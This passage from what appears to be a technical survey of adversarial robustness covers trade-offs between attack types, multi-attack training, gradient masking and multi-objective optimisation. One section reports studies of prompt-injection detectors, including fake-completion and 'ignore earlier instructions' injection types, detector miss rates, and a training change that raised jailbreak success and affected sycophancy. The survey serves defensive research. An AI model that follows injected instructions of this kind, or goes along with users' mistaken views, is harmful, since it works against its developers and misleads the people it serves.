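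No other way of combining the features can do better on average. The small-change attack can make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label, and the few-feature attack can do the same to the strong feature. An input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$ could therefore be a $+1$ example after a small-change attack or a $-1$ example after a few-feature attack. Such inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

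Let $a$ be the share of these inputs that the classifier labels $+1$, and $b$ the share it labels $+1$ when the strong feature points to $-1$ and the weak ones to $+1$. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\text{small-change: } \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{few-feature: } \frac{b + (1-a)}{2}$$

They add up to 1 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The attackers may have stronger options within their limits, so average accuracy across the two attacks is at most 50%, which a classifier could reach by always answering $+1$. This result, Theorem 1, covers every possible classifier, including one that knows the distribution perfectly, so more data or a larger network would not help. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attack types mutually exclusive perturbations.

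A similar result holds for small-change and rotation attacks. Here the features form a grid, and a rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If a classifier ignores every position where the strong feature might end up, it has to rely on weak features, which the small-change attack can reverse. With at least 200 weak features and 49 possible positions, one classifier has an error rate of at most 8% under small-change attacks, and another has at most 5% under rotations. But any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

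### How far the theorem carries over

Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't prove that real classifiers face the same limit. They suggest that current models may rely on superficial patterns that behave somewhat like the features in the artificial task.

The theorem also depends on the attack limits. In a variant of the example, the small-change limit falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and the few-feature limit rises from 2 to 3. Tramèr and Boneh show that the following classifier is then right on at least 65% of inputs even when the attacker picks the better attack for each one:

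$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0) + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{400} x_i\Big)$$

The inner sign function limits how much an attacker can gain by changing the strong feature. However far $x_0$ moves, the score changes by at most 6. A small-change attack lowers the weak features' contribution by 6 as well, so after either attack the score still points to the correct label on average. A classifier that simply adds up weighted features can't do this. (An attacker who mixes the two attacks can still reduce any classifier to chance.)

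The impossibility also disappears if the input has another reliable feature that neither attack can change. Photographs contain many overlapping clues to what they show, and people can recognise a cat in a picture that is slightly rotated or has a few odd pixels. Real images therefore plausibly contain such features, but a network still has to learn them.

### Training on every type at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested two extensions of adversarial training. Both attack each training image with every listed type. If $A_k(x)$ is image $x$ after attack type $k$ and there are $K$ types, the losses for one image are

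$$\text{avg: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f_\theta(A_k(x)), y) \qquad\qquad \text{max: } \max_k\; \ell(f_\theta(A_k(x)), y)$$

"Avg" training learns from all the altered versions of each image to reduce the average risk, with every attack type weighted equally. "Max" training learns only from the version with the highest loss, to reduce the union risk. Every attack type has as many examples as there are training images, so rarity doesn't explain any remaining difficulty. The computation both methods need grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

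The table shows union accuracy, which is 100% minus union risk. The last column shows the highest union accuracy a single model could reach if it matched the specialists, which are models each trained on one attack type, and if its failures under different attacks overlapped as much as possible.

| Test | Best specialist | "Avg" | "Max" | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small-change and few-pixel | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
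| CIFAR-10, small-change and rotation | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, small-change and rotation | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, small-change, few-pixel and intermediate | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |

Training on several types of attack helped in every case, and it helped a great deal when one of them was rotation. "Max" was slightly better than "avg" throughout, but each test used only 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

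Part of the shortfall arises because the two attacks defeat different images. In the first row, the "max" model was 65.7% accurate under small-change attacks and 62.5% under few-pixel attacks, while the specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2%. The "max" model's lower accuracy under few-pixel attacks accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point shortfall. The other 1.4 points come from images that only the small-change attack defeated.

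This is evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The CIFAR-10 models trained on several attack types classified 100% of their attacked training images correctly, so they had enough capacity to fit both types. They made their errors on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models may have memorised more because they did not learn features that withstand both attacks. More varied training images might then reduce the gap, which they could not do in the artificial task.

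The rotation test on CIFAR-10 gives another reason to doubt that the conflict is inherent. Rotating a photograph leaves black areas at its edges. A simple program could check for them, sending images that have them to the rotation specialist and the rest to the small-change specialist. Its average accuracy across the two attacks would be about 77%, so a better solution existed than the one "avg" training found, which reached 73.0%.

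Simply combining specialist classifiers doesn't work in general. Each one is reliable only under its own attack, so the system must identify which attack it faces, and an attacker can try to fool that step too.

### When a model only looks robust

Gradient masking is another cause of the poor result with three attack types on MNIST. Most attacks in adversarial training use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. A model masks its gradients if harmful changes exist but the gradient does not point towards them. Such a model can score well against gradient-based attacks without being robust.

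Tramèr and Boneh traced how this happened in a model trained only on small-change attacks. Pixels in MNIST images are mostly 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the attack could change each by at most 0.3. The network's first layer had learned filters that compute roughly

$$\max(0,\; x - 0.3)$$

for a pixel value $x$. A black pixel gives zero, and still gives zero after any change the small-change attack can make. This is a real defence against that attack.

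A few-pixel or intermediate attack can raise a black pixel to 0.5, which activates the filter. But the filter's slope at $x = 0$ is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to raise. The loss behaves like a step function, staying flat until the pixel passes 0.3.

This model was 78% accurate against a standard gradient-based version of the intermediate attack, but 14% accurate against a version that uses only the model's answers, not its gradients. For few-pixel attacks, the figures were 67% and 15%.

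Training against gradient-based attacks can even encourage masking. The small-change specialist had a lower training loss on the gradient-based intermediate attack than the model trained on that attack, although the specialist was much less robust. The "avg" and "max" models trained on all three types learned similar filters. The "max" model was 75.7% accurate under the gradient-based intermediate attack but 56.0% accurate when the researchers counted the most successful of several attack methods for each image. Its low union accuracy may therefore reflect the attacks used in training as much as a conflict between attack types. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't need gradients, which takes a lot of computation, or extending methods that prove a model's robustness mathematically.

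Rotation attacks need a different kind of search even without masking. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient does not reliably find the most damaging rotation or shift. Tramèr and Boneh therefore tested their models by trying the small rotations and shifts one by one.

### How training on one type affects the others

Later, in *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) took a CIFAR-10 model trained on small-change attacks and trained it further on few-pixel attacks. After one pass through the data, the model had lost much of its resistance to small-change attacks. They regard the conflict between these two types as the main one among the three norm-based attacks, because these two allow the attacker the widest range of changes and differ most from each other.

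Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, extended this to a matrix of attack types. They started with a CIFAR-10 model trained on small-change attacks and fine-tuned it on one type after another, for three passes each. Each matrix entry is the change in accuracy under one attack type after training on a given type.

The effects are asymmetric. Training on small-change attacks raised accuracy under intermediate attacks by about 8 percentage points, while training on intermediate attacks lowered accuracy under small-change attacks by about 10. Averaged across the 11 types in the full matrix, training on Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and training on few-pixel attacks raised it by 5.3. Training on JPEG compression distortions lowered the average by 9.0 points, and training on wood-grain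 patterns lowered it by 10.8.

The entries in the paper's main matrix sum to −0.355, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. The full matrix sums to −1.58, an average loss of 1.3 percentage points per entry. These totals are small compared with many individual entries, and they depend on which attack types the researchers included. Training was also short. For one attack type, it even lowered accuracy under that same attack, which Wang and colleagues think longer training might prevent.

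They explain the losses by gradient conflict and by how far the weights move. Let $R$ be the average loss on an old and a new attack type, $\Delta\theta$ the change in the weights while the model learns the new type, and $\psi$ the angle between the gradients of $R$ and of the new type's loss. By their approximation, $R$ doesn't rise as long as $\psi$ is below 90 degrees and

$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert \nabla R \rVert \cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

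where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of $R$. For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the old type's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and the new type's is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the old type has brought the weight to 0, where the average loss is 0.25. Moving halfway to 1 cuts the average to 0.125, but moving all the way brings it back to 0.25. The formula gives the same limit, a distance of 1. Training on one type for too long can thus undo the benefit even when a good compromise exists.

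Mixing the types during training avoids much of this damage. When Wang and colleagues used "avg" training on 21 attack types, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 53.5% on the three norm-based types and from 35.9% to 49.5% on the other 18. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 82.9% to 84.6%. (Their own method chooses one type for each training step and achieves similar averages with about a twentieth of the computation.) The matrix therefore mainly shows the risk of training on one attack type at a time. But these are averages, so accuracy on one or more of the 21 types could still have been low.

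Union accuracy on the three norm-based types remains well below accuracy on unaltered images. Jiang and Singh reached up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning robust models. A smaller network trained from scratch reached 44.6%, with 81.2% accuracy on unaltered images. We can't compare these results directly with Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1% because Jiang and Singh allowed larger changes and included a third attack type. *S2O* later improved on their method by adding a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights.

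### Average and worst-case scores on many attacks

*MultiRobustBench*, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist. For model $h$ and attack $P$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy of a model trained on } P}$$

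The best average score across the 180 attacks was 67.8. When each model was scored only on the attack it handled worst, the best score was 3.3. If a specialist were 50% accurate under that attack, a score of 3.3 would mean 1.65% accuracy, while guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. All 16 models did worse than guessing in the worst case.

The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average score and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. In separate experiments, training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic attacks, which bend the image. Adding a million synthetic training images also raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score.

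None of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks in the test, and the model with the highest average score had trained on about 9% of them. The low worst-case scores therefore mostly reflect failure on unseen attacks, or on stronger versions of familiar ones, and don't show that the nine attack types are incompatible. Wang and colleagues' more recent models averaged between 51.9 and 61.9 on the benchmark, but their paper does not give worst-case scores.

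### Do text detectors face the same conflict?

Theorem 1 does not apply directly to a detector, because its proof requires attacks on both classes that make a $+1$ example after one attack look like a $-1$ example after another. People who send harmless inputs to a detector usually aren't trying to get them flagged.

This makes a large difference in the artificial task. Let $+1$ mean "attack" and suppose only attackers alter their inputs. A detector can then flag an input if either the strong feature or the sum of the weak features is positive. The small-change attack can't flip the strong feature, and the few-feature attack can hardly move the sum, so the detector catches about 97% of either type. It flags about 4.5% of harmless inputs, roughly twice as many as a detector that checks only one of the two. The conflict therefore appears as extra false positives, as it did with Akhi's encoded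 prompts.

The most direct test on prompt injection found no conflict. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on how the language model Qwen3-8B divided its attention between the developer's instructions and the data. Each probe was trained on one of six injection types, including fake completions (text that makes the task look finished) and plain requests to ignore earlier instructions. Every probe had an AUC of 1.000 on every type. A probe trained on all six types ranked the prompts equally well and gave more accurate probabilities.

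However, the test was too easy to show whether adding one type of attack makes another harder to detect, because every score was perfect. The attacks came from a few templates and all asked the model to output one of 100 fixed strings. The result also depends on the detector, since ProtectAI's text classifier missed 66% of the injections when the task was summarisation.

For some detectors, the form of the input may matter more than the attack inside it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined PIGuard, whose training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent. These instructions appeared in short prompts in the training data but inside tool outputs in the test. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with new instructions. Training on an instruction gave no visible advantage, so if better detection of some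 attacks worsens detection of others, the trade-off may be between input formats rather than kinds of instruction.

The clearest conflict in text so far is in the behaviour of language models rather than detectors. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained models to behave consistently under several kinds of pressure. Training against frustrated responses lowered the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Training on jailbreaks did not reduce jailbreaks, but it lowered a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view, from 1.00 to 0.42. The paper concludes that training against one threat also helps with another when both need the same correction, and can make the other worse when they need opposite corrections.

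There is reason to expect less conflict for a detector, because it should flag every attack type, but none of these experiments tests this properly. A proper test would train a separate detector on each attack type and one detector on all of them, with plenty of examples of each type, and compare their detection rates at the same false positive rate.

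## How does multi-objective training balance average and worst-case error?

When improving accuracy on one attack type lowers it on another, a developer has to decide how to balance the two. Multi-objective training makes this choice explicit by treating each type's loss as a separate objective. Some methods change what the classifier minimises, which determines the compromise it reaches. Others change individual training steps so that progress on one type doesn't undo progress on another. In a simple example, changing the objective greatly improves detection of a rare attack with little loss in average performance. Experiments on real images have mostly found small differences between methods, and many published scores are averages, which could be good even if the classifier fails on one type.

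### The Pareto front

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) defines one model as dominating another if its loss is no higher on any objective and lower on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the losses of all such models form the Pareto front. Along the front, lowering one loss always raises another.

The earlier detector with a fixed false-alarm budget has a simple front. If a share $b$ of the budget goes to type A (95% of attacks) and the rest to type B, it catches $D_A = \sqrt{b}$ of A and $D_B = \sqrt{1-b}$ of B, so every split satisfies

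$$D_A^2 + D_B^2 = 1$$

This is a quarter circle. A detector that caught 60% of each type would lie inside it, because $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$, which is less than 1. It would waste part of its budget, since an even split catches 70.7% of each type.

A detector can be on the Pareto front and still miss most attacks of one type. The ERM solution catches 99.9% of A and only 5.3% of B, but it is Pareto optimal because any improvement on B lowers detection of A. The even split is also Pareto optimal, and it has the lowest worst-type risk. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much each type matters.

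The choice of trade-off matters only if the objectives compete. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that a network with enough capacity can minimise all its training losses at once. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, so every choice of weights leads to the same losses. Importance weighting lost its effect for a similar reason when networks fitted all their training examples. A multi-objective method therefore has most influence when something prevents a perfect fit, such as limited capacity, strong regularisation or a limit on false alarms.

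### What a weighted sum can reach

The simplest way to combine the objectives is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses, $\sum_k w_k L_k$. ERM does this with each type's share of the training sample as its weight. If all the weights are positive, the minimum always lies on the Pareto front. In the budget example, the ratio of the two detection rates equals the ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{D_A}{D_B} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

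Weights of 95 and 5 make detection of A 19 times as high as detection of B, and equal weights make the two equal. Every point on the quarter circle corresponds to some pair of weights.

However, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of the front. In the two-point example from Sagawa and colleagues, the compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, while each specialist has a loss of 0 on one point and 1.0 on the other. The compromise model is Pareto optimal, but every weighted sum of the two losses is lower for one of the specialists, so minimizing a weighted sum never selects the compromise.

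Hu, Xian and colleagues studied how often this happens in linear networks with too few hidden units for the number of tasks. With one hidden unit and $k$ tasks, the achievable results form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces. Balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach. The front lies on a single surface only if the tasks are compatible in a specific sense, and randomly chosen tasks become very unlikely to be compatible as their number grows.

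The researchers also trained 100,000 such networks to predict three of the forces in a robot, each with a different random weighting of the three errors. The networks tended to predict one or two of the forces well and the rest poorly. Two versions of a multi-objective method described below found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached. These were linear models that predicted numbers, so the result may not carry over to attack classifiers.

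Choosing randomly between models makes the front convex. If a system uses one model with probability $r$ and another with probability $1-r$, its expected loss is the average of their losses, weighted by those probabilities. In the two-point example, using each specialist half the time gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both points, which is better than the compromise. Random choice is less useful against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of reaching the model that fails on that attack, at least one of five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time.

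### Losses between the average and the worst case

A developer can blend the average loss with the loss on the worst type:

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_k p_k L_k + \lambda \max_k L_k$$

Here $p_k$ is type $k$'s share of the attacks. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much extra weight goes to whichever type is currently worst. The blend is ERM when $\lambda = 0$ and the group DRO objective when $\lambda = 1$.

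In the budget example, let each type's loss be the share of its attacks that the detector misses. With $\lambda = 0.3$, and B as the worst type, the weights are

$$w_A = 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.665 \qquad\qquad w_B = 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335$$

The detector should therefore catch about twice as large a share of A as of B. On the quarter circle, it catches 89.3% of A and 45.0% of B, for an average of 87.1%. The weights become equal at $\lambda = 0.474$, where the detector catches 70.7% of both. Raising $\lambda$ further changes nothing, because if the detector did better on B than on A, A would become the worst type and receive the extra weight.

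Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst-handled share $\tau$ of attacks. For attack types, one can write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \max_q \sum_k q_k L_k \qquad \text{with } 0 \le q_k \le \frac{p_k}{\tau} \text{ and } \sum_k q_k = 1$$

The objective equals the average at $\tau = 1$, and smaller values of $\tau$ focus it on a worse tail. In the example, the tail at $\tau = 0.15$ contains all of B, which gets a third of the weight, and enough of A to make up the rest. The detector then catches 89.4% of A and 44.7% of B.

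A tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed as an extension of ERM, weights losses exponentially. Applied to attack types, it is

$$J_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_k p_k e^{tL_k}$$

As *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the result approaches the average as $t$ approaches 0 and the largest loss as $t$ grows. A negative $t$ does the opposite and moves the result towards the smallest loss, so a developer who wants to protect rare attacks needs a positive one. The gradient of type $k$ gets the weight

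$$\frac{p_k e^{tL_k}}{\sum_j p_j e^{tL_j}}$$

For example, if the loss is 0.2 on A and 2.0 on B, B's share of the weight rises from 5% under ERM to 24% at $t = 1$ and 66% at $t = 2$. These weights depend only on the current losses, unlike Group DRO's, which build up over many steps.

In the budget example, all three losses can produce the same detectors. Each row below gives the settings that lead to one of them.

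| Blend $\lambda$ | CVaR tail $\tau$ | Tilt $t$ | A caught | B caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 5.3% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 98.6% | 16.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 2.7 | 95.4% | 30.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 5.1 | 89.3% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 13.6 | 79.8% | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| 0.474 or more | 0.10 or less | infinite | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The first improvements on B lower the average only slightly. Going from $\lambda = 0$ to 0.1 triples detection of B and lowers the average by 0.6 points. Going from 0.4 to 0.474 improves detection of B by a similar number of points but lowers the average by 8.1. ERM has the highest possible average, where the curve is flat, so small moves away from it reduce the average very little. A developer who is unsure how attackers will behave could therefore choose a small $\lambda$ rather than the worst-case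 optimum.

### How the three losses differ in practice

The choice of loss matters more with more than two attack types, because the blend gives all its extra weight to the worst type, while CVaR can spread it over several. However, CVaR limits each type's weight to $p_k/\tau$. The obfuscated and split prompts that Akhi added made up about 0.5% of the training sample. With $\tau = 0.1$, they could get at most 5% of the weight, however badly the detector handled them. To protect very rare attacks, the developer would need to use a much smaller $\tau$ or replace the training frequencies with shares that reflect the harm each type could do.

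A tilted loss has no such limit, but the right $t$ depends on the scale of the losses, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling $t$. The tilted loss also changes smoothly when a different type becomes the worst, whereas the maximum switches abruptly. Li and colleagues describe tilting as a smooth approximation to a superquantile (CVaR) method.

All three need a separate loss for each attack type. CVaR over individual examples reweights them without groups, which doesn't protect rare attacks. Researchers have also used CVaR over random changes to a single input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind with ordinary adversarial training across 229 models. Adversarial training usually did better against both random and worst-case changes, though it lost more accuracy on unaltered inputs. These results are weak evidence about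 CVaR over attack types, which the benchmark did not test.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that if the training loss is a reliable estimate of the true loss for every group, the same holds for the tilted loss at every value of $t$, because the tilted loss can never change by more than the largest change in any one group's loss. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the guarantee for the group with the least reliable estimate. If the loss on nine training examples of an attack type is 0.3 below the true loss for that type, the tilted loss may be too low by as much as 0.3.

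The same paper discusses tilting at two levels, within groups and between them. A developer could use a negative tilt within each attack type to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples, and a positive tilt between types to emphasise the type with the highest error.

Minimizing these losses can also reach some compromises that weighted sums cannot. In the two-point example with equal shares, each specialist has a blended loss of $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$, while the compromise has a loss of 0.6 for any $\lambda$, so minimizing the blend selects the compromise whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.2.

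Another option is to set a minimum detection rate for the rare type and maximize the average detection rate subject to that minimum. If the budget detector must catch at least half of B, it can catch 86.6% of A, for an average of 84.8%. A developer may find it easier to justify such a minimum than a value of $\lambda$ or $t$.

*A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (Zhao and Kronqvist, 2024) uses constraints of this kind to repair a trained image classifier. The method looks for the smallest change to the network's weights that makes it classify a given set of attacked images correctly without raising the loss on the original training data. If no such change exists, the developer can allow a small rise in the training loss. The constraints cover only the given images, though, so a network repaired with few examples of a rare attack might still misclassify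 new ones.

### When training steps conflict

The methods above decide how much each type counts, but a weighted step can still raise the loss on one of the types. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of the losses on A and B are

$$g_A = (2, 0) \qquad\qquad g_B = (-1, 1)$$

A small step against a vector $d$ lowers A's loss in proportion to $g_A \cdot d$ and B's loss in proportion to $g_B \cdot d$. The ERM gradient is $0.95\,g_A + 0.05\,g_B = (1.85, 0.05)$. Its dot product with $g_B$ is $-1.8$, so a step against it raises B's loss. This is called gradient conflict, and it can occur whenever the angle between two gradients exceeds 90 degrees.

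Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. If two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other, then adds the results:

$$g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\, g_B = (2,0) + (-1,1) = (1,1)$$

$$g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\, g_A = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,1)$$

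The sum is $(1,2)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. For two gradients, Sener and Koltun give the weight on $g_A$ as

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_B - g_A)\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A - g_B\rVert^2} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

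If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead. Here the result is $0.4\,g_A + 0.6\,g_B = (0.2, 0.6)$. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally. MGDA normally computes a separate gradient for each type, so it needs more computation as the number of types grows. Sener and Koltun found a way to avoid most of this computation when all the tasks use the same inputs, but different attacks produce different inputs.

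*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, which considers all vectors within a set distance of the average gradient and chooses the one that gives the largest improvement to whichever objective improves least. In the example, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the vector may differ from the average by up to half the average's length, CAGrad gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, which happens to point in the same direction as MGDA's.

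| Method | Step direction (before the minus sign) | Effect on A's loss | Effect on B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with a 95/5 split | (1.85, 0.05) | Falls by 3.7 | Rises by 1.8 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | Falls by 2 | Falls by 1 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | Falls by 0.4 | Falls by 0.4 |
| CAGrad | (0.25, 0.75) | Falls by 0.5 | Falls by 0.5 |

The effects are per unit of step size, for very small steps. The vectors have different lengths, so only the balance between A and B is comparable across rows.

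Conflict between gradients isn't always harmful, because the steps may still lead to the best overall compromise. Yu and colleagues argue that it does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step that looks good for the dominant objective may then help it less, and hurt the other more, than expected. Their theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step. The more unequal the gradients' lengths, the less conflict it requires. In the example, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are too similar in length to meet this requirement, but they meet it easily once they are multiplied by 0.95 and 0.05. PCGrad is therefore a plausible method for rare attacks, if the curvature and step size also meet the theorem's conditions.

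### Reaching the front doesn't mean protecting the rare type

Neither PCGrad nor MGDA is designed to minimize worst-type risk. In the budget example, every split is on the Pareto front because moving budget to one type always takes it from the other. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so both methods produce a step of zero and leave the detector where it started. A detector that started at the ERM solution would still catch 5.3% of B.

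MGDA can also stop too early. If the model has already learned A so well that $g_A$ is zero, the shortest average of the two gradients is also zero, however high the loss on B. A detector that has learned the common attacks this well could then stop learning the rare one, whereas in ordinary training B's gradient would still change the model.

Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of their sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect random variation between training batches to prevent the second outcome in practice. PCGrad is harder to analyse with more than two objectives. The CAGrad paper notes that in this case PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and depends on projecting the gradients in a random order. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) shows that PCGrad then amounts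 to randomly reweighting the losses, and suggests that this randomness may explain some of its benefit by acting as regularisation.

Several comparisons suggest that simpler methods do about as well as specialised ones. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that weighted sums with well-chosen weights matched specialised methods on various language and vision tasks. It attributes some earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines and faulty evaluation. Hu, Xian and colleagues accept these findings but note that the theory behind them assumes convexity, so it can't explain why weighted sums work so well in deep networks. None of these comparisons concerned attacks, but they suggest that a developer should tune a weighted sum before trying anything more complicated.

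### Combining several attacks into one

Maini and colleagues proposed an alternative to "max" training called multi steepest descent. Instead of running a separate attack for each type, it combines the types while it builds the attack. For each image, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current pixels.
2. Make one candidate change for each attack type. The small-change candidate moves every pixel value by the same amount, the intermediate one follows the gradient, and the few-pixel one changes only the values with the largest gradients.
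3. Bring each candidate back within the limit for its own type.
4. Calculate the classifier's loss on each candidate, keep the one with the highest loss, and start the next round from there.

After a fixed number of rounds, the classifier trains on the resulting image. An attack can therefore start by changing a few pixels and finish by making small changes, which separate attacks can't do. The final image still stays within the limit for at least one type of attack.

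Maini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies under attack:

| Training method | Small-change | Intermediate | Few-pixel | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| "Max" | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Multi steepest descent gained 6.4 points of union accuracy over "avg" training, mainly by improving accuracy on the attack type where it was lowest. On unaltered images, it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 84.6% for "avg". "Max" training did worst even though it targets union risk directly, so a suitable objective can still give a poor result if training optimises it poorly.

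On handwritten digits, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". It was also easier to tune. About 40% of its training settings gave more than 50% accuracy in a quicker worst-case test, while only 10% of the settings for "max" gave more than 40%. Many of the "max" and "avg" models had masked gradients and failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

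Later results show a smaller advantage. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, took a CIFAR-10 model trained on small-change attacks, fine-tuned it with each method for three passes through the data, and tested the resulting models with stronger attacks.

| Fine-tuning method | Average of three types | Union accuracy | Seconds per pass |
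|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 7.7% | n/a |
| One random type per batch | 53.0% | 41.0% | 161 |
| "Avg" | 52.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| "Max" | 52.8% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 53.0% | 42.6% | 306 |
| Croce and Hein's method | 53.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Every method greatly improved union accuracy, and the best and worst were only two points apart. Croce and Hein's method had the highest average accuracy, while multi steepest descent had the highest union accuracy. Fine-tuning a robust model may be easier than training from scratch, which could explain why the choice of method mattered less here.

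Croce and Hein save time by alternating between small-change and few-pixel attacks and never training on intermediate ones. They argue that if a linear classifier resists two sets of changes, it also resists every weighted average of a change from one set and a change from the other. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, these averages include every intermediate change up to a size of 0.61, above the attacker's limit of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them this is only a conjecture, but the results support it. The fine-tuned model was 68.1% accurate under intermediate attacks, about as accurate as the models trained on them.

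For some sets of attacks, a developer may therefore need to train only on the extremes. But both this argument and multi steepest descent rely on attacks that add changes to the same pixels, and neither has an obvious equivalent for encoded text and role-play prompts.

### Choosing one attack type per step

Wang and colleagues save computation by training on one attack type at a time and learning which to choose, instead of running every attack on every image. They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and must balance using the best option so far against trying the others.

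At each step, the method calculates two rewards for every type $v$. One measures how quickly the loss on $v$ itself has been falling. The method fits a straight line to the logarithm of that loss over the most recent steps that trained on $v$, then multiplies the downward slope by the type's importance weight $w_v$. The logarithm makes types with large and small losses comparable.

The other reward estimates how training on $v$ affects the other types:

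$$R_v^{\text{trade-off}} = \sum_{k \neq v} w_k \, \frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}} \, \log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{current}}}$$

The two values of $L_k$ are the losses from the last two times the method trained on type $k$, and $n_{v,k}$ is how many times it trained on $v$ between them. Suppose the loss on JPEG distortions rose from 1.0 to 1.2 over ten steps, four of which trained on blur. With an importance weight of 1, blur's reward falls by $0.4 \times \log 1.2$, or about 0.07. This is only a rough estimate of blur's effect, because its reward falls by the same amount even if one of the other six steps caused the entire increase.

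The method adds the two rewards to get $R_v$ and calculates a score:

$$S_v = e^{10 R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

$N_v$ is how often the method has chosen type $v$, and $N$ is the total over all types. The square root favours types the method has rarely chosen. After 2,100 steps, for example, it adds 1.24 for a type chosen 10 times and 0.39 for one chosen 100 times. The method then picks a type at random with probability proportional to $w_v S_v$, attacks a batch of images with it, and updates the classifier. The attacked images make up eight ninths of the loss, and the unaltered images make up the rest.

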